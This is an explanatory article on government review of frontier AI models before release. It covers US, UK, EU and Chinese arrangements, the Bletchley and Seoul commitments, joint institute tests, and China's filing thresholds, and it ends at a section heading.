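# Government review of frontier AI models before release: voluntary, discretionary and statutory access

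## What government review before release involves

Government review before release means that public officials examine an AI model before its developer offers it to the public or to ordinary customers. The review concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their day. General-purpose models can do many unrelated jobs. For example, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A model at the frontier one year may look ordinary the next. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have each set up some way to examine such models before release. These arrangements differ in what officials may ask for and what they can do once the developer responds.

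Outside China, three public bodies do most of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and has recently become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, tests leading models with their developers' consent. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and can request information, evaluate models and apply sanctions.

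### Why look before release

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot undo an attack someone has already carried out with it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy), it cannot recall the model either.

The case for reviewing models before release is clearest with cyberattacks, because defenders need time to prepare. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) points out that developers learn what a model can do weeks or months before the institutions that would have to defend against its misuse. Its example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first held back from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. UK AISI found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Software patches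 take time to write and longer to install, so a hospital that learns of a flaw only on the day the model is released has no head start on attackers.

This is a reason for early review by someone outside the company, but not necessarily by a government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for government review because the US government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. For example, a company's own chemist may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a nerve agent supplies a missing step, because the material to compare it with is secret.

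In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) favour early review but concede that a developer that takes part releases its model later than one that does not, and that someone could sincerely think the security gain too small to justify the delay. Review before release also suits only dangerous capabilities that testers can measure in days or weeks. CAISI accordingly concentrates on what NIST terms "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Harms that build up through long use, such as a person's dependence on a chatbot, mostly appear after release.

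### The steps of a review

A review usually begins when the developer tells the reviewers that a model is coming. Under a voluntary arrangement, developers do this by choice, but EU law requires them to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

The developer then gives testers access to the model, either by letting them send questions to it over a connection to the developer's servers or by supplying a copy for a secure government facility. Testers often want a safeguards-off model, a version with refusals and filters reduced or removed, and developers frequently provide one, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it could help a user who gets around the refusal. To measure how well the safeguards hold, testers need the version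 that the public will get.

Testing a model before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's account of UK AISI's first twelve months, describes several methods that the institute combines because no single test is enough. Automated benchmarks give a quick measure of a model's abilities by asking it hundreds of questions. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students attempt parts of a potentially harmful task, and researchers measure whether the model's help makes them better at it. All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to draw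 out its ability, and it takes effort to tell which. The methods are still unsettled. In late November 2026, NIST was still seeking public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about uplift studies ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the current US government term for AI).

The testers then report their findings, usually to the developer and other parts of government. Outsiders may see little of these findings. Ilott and Leung write that UK AISI cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. They also write that its tests are not "government safety certificates", and the institute never endorses a model as safe.

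After receiving the report, the developer might strengthen a filter, retrain the model, limit the launch to selected customers or postpone it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes UK AISI working with companies to turn its findings into stronger safeguards, and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". In both descriptions, the company still decides whether to release the model. Whether officials can take that decision away from the company depends on their legal powers.

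### Access, duties and the power to stop

"Mandatory testing" can mean a right for officials to access a model, a duty on the developer to test it or report on it, or a power to delay or stop its release. A regime can have any one of these without the others.

A government can impose duties on developers without having a right of access or a power to stop a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it gives state officials no right to test a model before launch and no say over the launch date. A power to stop can also exist alone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models that no law had required the company to submit for testing. A right of access alone would let officials test a model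 for, say, three weeks but leave the launch date to the company. CAISI and UK AISI lack even that right and see models only because developers let them. The EU AI Office has some form of all three powers, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), though developers in Europe need no approval before launch.

The government's power to stop a release is weaker when developers can go ahead unless officials intervene, and stronger under licensing, when developers must wait for approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls licensing "approval regulation" and compares it with the way US agencies certify aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. It considers requiring approval before a developer trains a model, releases its weights or opens remote access. An understaffed regulator can delay developers under licensing, whereas under the weaker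 power it can let models reach the public without adequate review.

Governments can also acquire these powers in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which companies first share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies later run tests too, and regulators might eventually decide whether to authorise a risky model. If the evidence fell short, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards or further training before release. A country could stop at any stage, so supporting compulsory testing does not commit anyone to licensing.

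### Legal bases, from promise to statute

A public promise is the weakest basis for a review. Ilott and Leung recount that, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. A company that breaks such a promise risks little more than its reputation.

A signed agreement adds working terms, such as confidentiality and the handling of test versions, but does little to compel companies to take part. The Next Web reports that CAISI's agreements are not contracts and that companies can withdraw at any time. Third parties can also pressure companies over whether to consent. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but reversed the request by October 2026.

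An executive order, a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, has more force, but mainly over the agencies. It can compel a company only by drawing on a statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies in an emergency, to require testing of models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act could support compulsory vetting, because its information-gathering powers exist to find weak points in the country's industrial base. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 avoids this problem by asking only for voluntary access. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading it as authority for a licensing requirement.

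Officials can also apply a power that legislators wrote for another purpose to one model at a time. The June 2026 order to Anthropic is an example. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely rested on export-control rules, which let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation. Such a requirement is binding, but laws used in this way contain no test for dangerous AI, and Rozenshtein describes the letter as "standardless".

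A statute written for AI is the most binding basis for government review. Legislators can specify which models it covers, what officials may demand and how a company may object, and only legislators can change it. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are examples. More binding arrangements are not always clearer, however. A developer with a voluntary agreement may know far better what testers will ask for than a developer that has just received an export-control letter.

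### Two kinds of discretion

"Discretionary review" here means that officials decide case by case, without published criteria, which models to examine or restrict. The term can be ambiguous because a company also has discretion when it can legally share or withhold a model, but that is more clearly called voluntary access.

The two can coexist, and the company may then have very little freedom. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the US process of summer 2026 as informal, with no published criteria or timelines, and suggests that developers went along because resisting would have been worse for them than complying. Critics call the result de facto licensing, because companies in practice wait for approval that no law requires. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes this view of the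 US framework, calling it voluntary in name only. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had raised the same worry before the framework existed.

Statutory review sets triggers, powers, duties and remedies in law, but officials still have some discretion. According to Christoph, the EU AI Act lets the AI Office choose whether to request documents from many developers routinely or wait for a failure, and whether to settle a concern through dialogue before it leads to a fine. In California, too, much depends on how the state carries out its law, which is the subject of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Standardised review removes most discretion by applying the same written access conditions, tests and thresholds to every covered model. A scheme may or may not be standardised, whether it is voluntary or statutory.

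### Five questions to ask of any regime

1. Who decides which models are covered? It may be the developer, an official or a threshold in law. Under the June 2026 US order the director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds remain unknown to the public and much of the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if the criteria are narrow or major developers decline to take part.
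2. When does access start, and how long does it last? Ball and Frazier propose two or three weeks before general release; the US order allows up to 30 days before a model goes to selected outside organisations. A long window is of little use without enough testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models.
3. Which version and what information do testers get? An early version may lack abilities that the final one has. Testers who see the developer's own results can also avoid repeating work, and can check whether their elicitation was good enough.
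4. Who sees the results? If only the developer does, nobody else can prepare. Full publication, on the other hand, could hand attackers a guide.
5. What can follow from a bad result? The possibilities run from a private conversation, through required safeguards and fines, to a ban on release. A power on paper may also go unused, which is why the scoring in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, includes a separate item for whether an authority has in fact suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024.

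### One model under three regimes

Suppose a company plans to release a model, Heron, on 1 March. With its safeguards off, Heron can find unknown flaws in the software that hospitals use and write working attacks that exploit them. The company's own tests have missed this.

Under voluntary access, the company gives government testers a version with the safeguards off ten days before launch. The testers find the problem on the seventh day and tell the company, which can postpone the launch and build a better filter, or go ahead on 1 March because of a competitor's launch date. If it goes ahead, officials can warn the hospitals if the agreement lets them share the findings, but they cannot hold Heron back. If the company had never signed an agreement, officials would have learned of the flaw when everyone else did.

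Discretionary review may start when a business partner that has tried Heron calls an official. The official asks the company to wait and, when it hesitates, finds an export-control rule that can be used to block the release. Heron is off the market within a day, faster than most statutory procedures would allow. The company then asks what it must fix to release the model again, but there is no written standard. A rival's model with the same ability stays on sale because nobody called an official about it.

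Now suppose a statute covers any model that scores above a set threshold on a cyber test. The company must run the test, notify the regulator 30 days before launch and hand over a version with its safeguards turned off. The regulator finds the flaw and orders a fix in writing, with reasons, and the company may appeal to a court. Its rival faces the same procedure. The procedure applies only if Heron scores above the threshold. If legislators had been thinking of biological weapons and had written a biology test into the law instead, the regulator would have no right to examine Heron. And if the law covers Heron but the regulator has too few testers to find the flaw within 30 days, the model goes on sale on 1 March with the flaw still in it.

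## 2023 and 2024: the first voluntary promises and tests

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangerous behaviour, and to share information about risks with governments. The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's best at the time, and the White House expected them to last until regulations replaced them. They did not give government testers a role. The first attempt to create such a role came in November 2023, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park.

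### The agreement at Bletchley Park

Britain wanted its own testers so that it would not have to rely on the companies' results. Emran Mian, a senior official in the science and technology department, told the committee that the government was wary of commercial pressure in "the rush to market" and of companies "marking their own homework". *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for UK AISI, also criticised developers' safety research for following no common standard of quality.

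On 2 November ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies discussed testing in a closed session. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but is not listed among the session's participants. The UK government, as host, recorded what the session agreed in a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), which is the closest thing to a written version of what ministers later called the Bletchley agreement.

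In it, the participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments acknowledged their growing role in making sure that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models, and said that these tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". They also planned to share results, as far as was safe, with other countries where the developer would offer the model.

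None of this specified what a company should hand over. "The next generation" could mean every new model or only a large step up from the last one, and "before" could mean a few hours or three months before release. The participants did not settle which version testers would get, or what a company should do if they found something alarming. It was also unclear which government would do the testing. The passage on outside evaluation covered models developed within each government's own country, and of the companies present, only Google DeepMind had its headquarters in Britain. Another sentence preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where people use a model, but created no obligations that those governments could enforce.

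British ministers described the outcome in firmer terms. In a statement to Parliament a week later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the government welcomed companies' commitments to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, called the outcome a "landmark agreement" that companies had signed up to voluntarily, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023).

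Donelan also said the government had not legislated because a bill takes about a year to pass in Britain, and she expected the next models within six months. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually, but she wanted to understand the risks first and feared that a hasty law would stifle innovation. These were sensible reasons to start with a promise, but they left the institute's access dependent on companies reading the Bletchley text as ministers did.

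### Missing models

Within three months, developers were asking how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). They also wanted the institute to work faster. People close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product because of a test. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered that companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release and that his institute was putting this into practice. A government spokesperson said that where testers found risks, "we would expect them [the companies] to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

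In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release, but that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also among the world's leading developers, had not. The report did not establish what the other companies at Bletchley had done.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, collected the companies' replies in its newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without first giving the British institute access to it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American rules. People at other developers worried that trade secrets might leak or that testing would delay launches.

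The center took the episode as a strong signal that nobody should trust companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had made a commitment at all. One suspected that the whole agreement was the chair's statement, which contains no specific promise. Others replied that if there had been no commitment, the companies would surely have said so when reporters asked. The published wording is too vague for anyone to prove a breach, and Meta's argument about jurisdiction fits it fairly well. But in their recorded replies, the companies talked about practicality and nationality, and do not seem to have denied that they had agreed to something. This suggests that they knew what Britain expected of them.

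The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that the reported lack of access would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission. It asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, and to say what the institute had found and whether developers had declined to make changes. It also asked ministers to name any company that had refused access and to give the company's reasons.

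At the time, outsiders could not check for themselves. The UK AI Safety Institute had begun testing by February 2024, choosing models partly by how much computation was used to train them and how widely available they would be. In May it published results for five models that were already public. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it declined to say who had developed them.

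In June 2024 Anthropic said that it had given the UK AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and that the institute had shared its results with its US counterpart under an agreement between the two. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move" and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had supplied models so far. In January 2025 TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public launch. One of the three was Google's Gemini Ultra. Two people with knowledge of that test told the magazine that it found no significant risks that were not already known.

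The government, now led by a different party, answered the committee that same month. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of the response, reports that the institute was working with several developers but that many of the details were too commercially sensitive to publish. The law firm Wiggin adds that work was continuing on access agreements for testing before and after release. Parliament therefore did not get its list of refusals, and the institute was still negotiating access more than a year after Bletchley.

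### The Seoul commitments

By then companies had made a second, more detailed set of promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The group was wider than at Bletchley and included Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government.

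Each company promised to set in advance the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it had chosen them, and check how close each model came. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

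That is a clearer consequence than anything in the Bletchley text. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If its new model can do this and every filter fails, the company has publicly promised not to release it. But the company wrote the threshold, ran the test and judged whether the filters were good enough. Another company could set a different threshold and release a similar model without breaking its promise.

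Governments had a smaller part here than the Bletchley session had suggested. Companies were to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and these might come from independent testers, a company's home government or another body that the government approved of. They were also to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders "as appropriate". They promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no government takes part.

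The companies defined a home government as the government of the country where they are headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that was the US government, so the commitments did little to strengthen Britain's claim to see their models. Companies also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including home governments, which would give officials documents but not necessarily a model to test.

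Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summit's international review of AI risks, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes him as saying that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. When the magazine asked the British government about the missing models and whether it would make such promises compulsory, a spokesperson called the commitments "a historic first" and did not answer either question directly.

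### A duty to report in the United States

The United States did have a compulsory measure during these two years. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part used the Defense Production Act, the emergency supply law, to impose duties on companies.

The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no model known at the time had reached. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Computation is easy to count, and a company can estimate it before training begins, so officials could learn of a large model early. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a model trained just below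 the threshold could be more capable than one just above it if its developer had better methods or data.

A company training a covered model, or planning to, had to tell the government what it was doing, how it protected the work from intruders, and who held the model's weights and how they guarded them. It also had to report the model's results in red-team tests and any steps taken to make it safer. Companies that owned very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter, but it never finalized the rule.

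In practice, the order had the company do the testing and the government receive the results, though people often describe it as a testing requirement, and the British committee wrote that it placed safety testing requirements on developers. An official could read that a model had failed to help with a cyberattack but could not try the attack. This matters most when a company has missed something. In the example of Heron, the imaginary model that finds flaws in hospital software, the company's own tests had not revealed the ability, so officials would have learned nothing about the danger even from a complete and honest report.

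Officials also could not use the order to stop a release. It was useful because it showed the government who was building the largest models and made it harder for a company to keep bad results to itself. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, which ended the reporting duty. Congress did not vote on the order or its revocation.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a mandatory licensing system aimed at extreme risks, and another group of lawmakers introduced a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Neither proposal became law, so the institute had to ask developers for access to their models.

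### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and AI developers. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that the companies were under growing scrutiny from regulators and that California's legislature was about to vote on a broad AI bill.

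Under the agreements, the institute would receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release". This was more definite than the wording used at Bletchley, because two named companies had now agreed to supply models to a named agency. The agreements also covered testing after release, when users start to find abilities and weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) also describes joint research on how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The research mattered because the institute was less than a year old and the companies knew their models far better than it did.

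The memoranda gave the institute no power to delay or block a launch, and no duty to tell the public what its testers found. The Congressional Research Service observes that the agreements did not provide for transparency about testing and did not include every frontier developer. Google, Meta and xAI had no such agreement with the institute in 2024. (The government renegotiated the two agreements and added other companies in 2025 and 2026.)

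### Two joint tests

The two institutes announced a partnership in April 2024 and that autumn carried out their first joint test of a model before its release. The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Staff at both institutes tested it during what they called "a limited period of pre-deployment access" and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. Four weeks after the launch, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a technical report with results on biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

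MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" side by side. For biology, they published only the American results.

Both institutes compared the new model with others that people could already use. The comparison mattered for a release decision because a model that is no better at hacking than those already available adds little to what an attacker can do. In the cyber tests, the model acted as an agent, running commands on a computer and trying again when they failed. The US institute gave it 40 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The upgraded Claude solved 13 of them (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

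UK AISI used a different set of challenges, sorted by difficulty, and got the opposite ranking. On tasks it rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, the upgraded model solved 36% and the best comparison model 29%. A reader who saw only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the new model was better at hacking. Running two sets of tests revealed the uncertainty, which is a good argument for having more than one institute.

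In the software tests, which included improving machine-learning programs, the new model did somewhat better than the older ones. Testers also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. The US institute used another language model to grade these answers, which allowed it to test many prompts but meant that some grades could be wrong.

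The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that testers with more time might have got the model to do more. They also said that nobody should take the report as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. Anthropic kept the final decision and released the model.

The second test was of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results about two weeks later. The tests again covered cyberattacks, biology and software, but not safeguards. o1 solved 45% of the same kind of public cyber challenges, ten percentage points more than the best earlier model. It solved three cryptography problems that none of the earlier models had solved. It had no such lead on UK AISI's own challenges. The institutes again warned that their time had been limited and their methods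 were unfinished.

These scores are now out of date, because companies replaced the models long ago and the tests are too easy for today's strongest models. The working arrangements have lasted better. Two governments had tested unreleased models from competing companies, shared findings with each other and the developers, and published many of the results, and the launches still went ahead. Companies that had feared leaks and long delays now had some evidence, though from only two tests, that testing need not cause either.

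Voluntary testing was limited because developers chose whether and when to take part. Anthropic released Claude 3 without British testing in March 2024, then supplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing three months later. Meta had no agreement with the US institute, although it published the weights of its models and so could not recall them. After January 2025 American developers no longer had even a duty to report. A company that had shared one model also did not have to share the next. In September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic kept its new model from UK AISI, although it had given the institute access to an earlier one, Mythos 5.

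## 2023 to 2026: China's compulsory filing before public release

China made review of generative AI compulsory on 15 August 2023, eleven weeks before the Bletchley summit, when its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect. Since then, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public has had to assess the chatbot's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Unlike developers in Britain or the United States, a Chinese developer that refused review could not lawfully run its model as a public chatbot.

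CAC and six other government bodies issued the Measures under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, without a vote by the legislature. The final text came only three months after the public draft, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) by 解 and 赵, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun. A broader AI law may follow. A Chinese foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into one, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

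### Which services must file

Article 17 of the Measures applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. A chatbot that answers questions from the public about the news clearly fits it, but a tool that only retouches photographs might not.

Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, however powerful, and use it internally without filing. The law firm Covington (2023) noted that the rules do not define "to the public" either, and expected officials to interpret it case by case.

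The filing duty applies to running a service, and Article 2 does not mention publishing a model's weights. *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which helps companies file, says that anyone who runs an open-source model independently or changes a model's weights probably needs a full filing. On this reading, a developer could publish weights without filing, and the duty would fall on whoever later used them to build a Chinese service. This gap is large because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon as these models caught up with the frontier.

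A company that only connects its product to a model someone else has filed can use a lighter procedure, called registration, at a local CAC office.

For services run from abroad, Article 20 lets CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking them. Companies reacted before the Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, telling their developers that they lacked the permits required by earlier rules on synthetic media, according to 解 and 赵. Foreign companies can still complete the procedure. Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a November 2026 headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

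### How an application moves

The company first assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it. Under the 2024 technical rules, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report. The company applies through the CAC office in its province, which passes the application to the national office. The national office publishes a filing number for each successful service, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for applicants.

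Article 17 refers to an older procedure for filing recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. It does not explicitly require a company to wait for approval. Scholars therefore disagree about whether the system amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their assessments with local offices and need no licence. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who writes that in practice regulators began treating registration "more like a licensing regime".

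For companies with their own models, Sheehan's description seems closer to practice in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its latest notice of completed filings, requires every live product to display the name and the filing or registration number of the model it uses, which a company cannot do until it has received that number. Zhang's description fits the many apps that call a filed model and deal only with a local office.

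Consultants give the best available figures for how long this takes. TJS, an advisory firm, says informal consultation adds one to three months before the formal application begins. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* puts the separate algorithm filing at up to 40 working days. Both firms sell help with the paperwork, so they have a reason to make the process sound slow. Even so, the consultation alone can take longer than the 30 days allowed by the US order of June 2026.

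The number of filings has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 services by the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with a further 955 apps and functions registered locally. Companies therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that the list includes DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot. CAC's notice counts only successful filings, so it does not show how many applicants failed, gave up or had to try again.

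### The tests

The Measures contain no numerical requirements. These first appeared in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and state security bodies helped draft it. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and has been in force since 1 November 2025. Its English version is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

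Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice. Content is "qualified" if it contains none of them.

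The company first checks its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and must not collect if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection. The main tests in the 2025 standard are then as follows:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
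| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

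The company draws these questions from banks it builds itself. The bank for testing answers needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on politics, public order or discrimination, and the company can divide the rest of the 2,000 as it likes. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and must update its questions every month.

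The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health. Without these questions, a company could pass the test by making its model refuse anything that sounded political.

Suppose a company tests a text chatbot called Lantern. People read 4,000 items of its training data and find 97% clean. Software checks a tenth of the data and finds 98.4% clean. People judge 931 of the model's answers clean out of 1,000, and software passes 918 of another 1,000. Lantern also refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse. It passes all of these tests but still fails overall, because it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer and the limit is 15.

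The company retrains Lantern to answer more questions. The model now refuses only nine of the harmless questions, but it fails again because it refuses only 281 of the forbidden ones, below the required 285.

The consequences of failing an item are less clear. Under the 2024 document, a company could report a failed item if it explained the failure and gave a plan to fix it, and the report would then conclude that the service partially met the requirements. Under the 2025 standard, an item is non-compliant if any required result is missing. Neither text requires CAC to reject the application, so officials keep some discretion despite the exact numbers. The tests are also less uniform than they look, because two companies can meet the same pass mark with questions of very different difficulty.

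The thresholds barely changed between the two versions, though most of them are now in an appendix of reference methods. The 2025 main text keeps only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% rate for answers. It adds checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and requirements for models that run on a user's own device. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that seven of the services filed in July and August 2026 run on phones. Under the standard, companies should reassess a model after an important update, but the editors of the English translation doubt how far anyone can enforce its stricter parts when companies release new models so quickly.

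China has also begun to regulate chatbots that imitate human companions. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from Han Kun, lists new measures on these services, and the filings CAC announced in November included one such service.

### Content review and capability review

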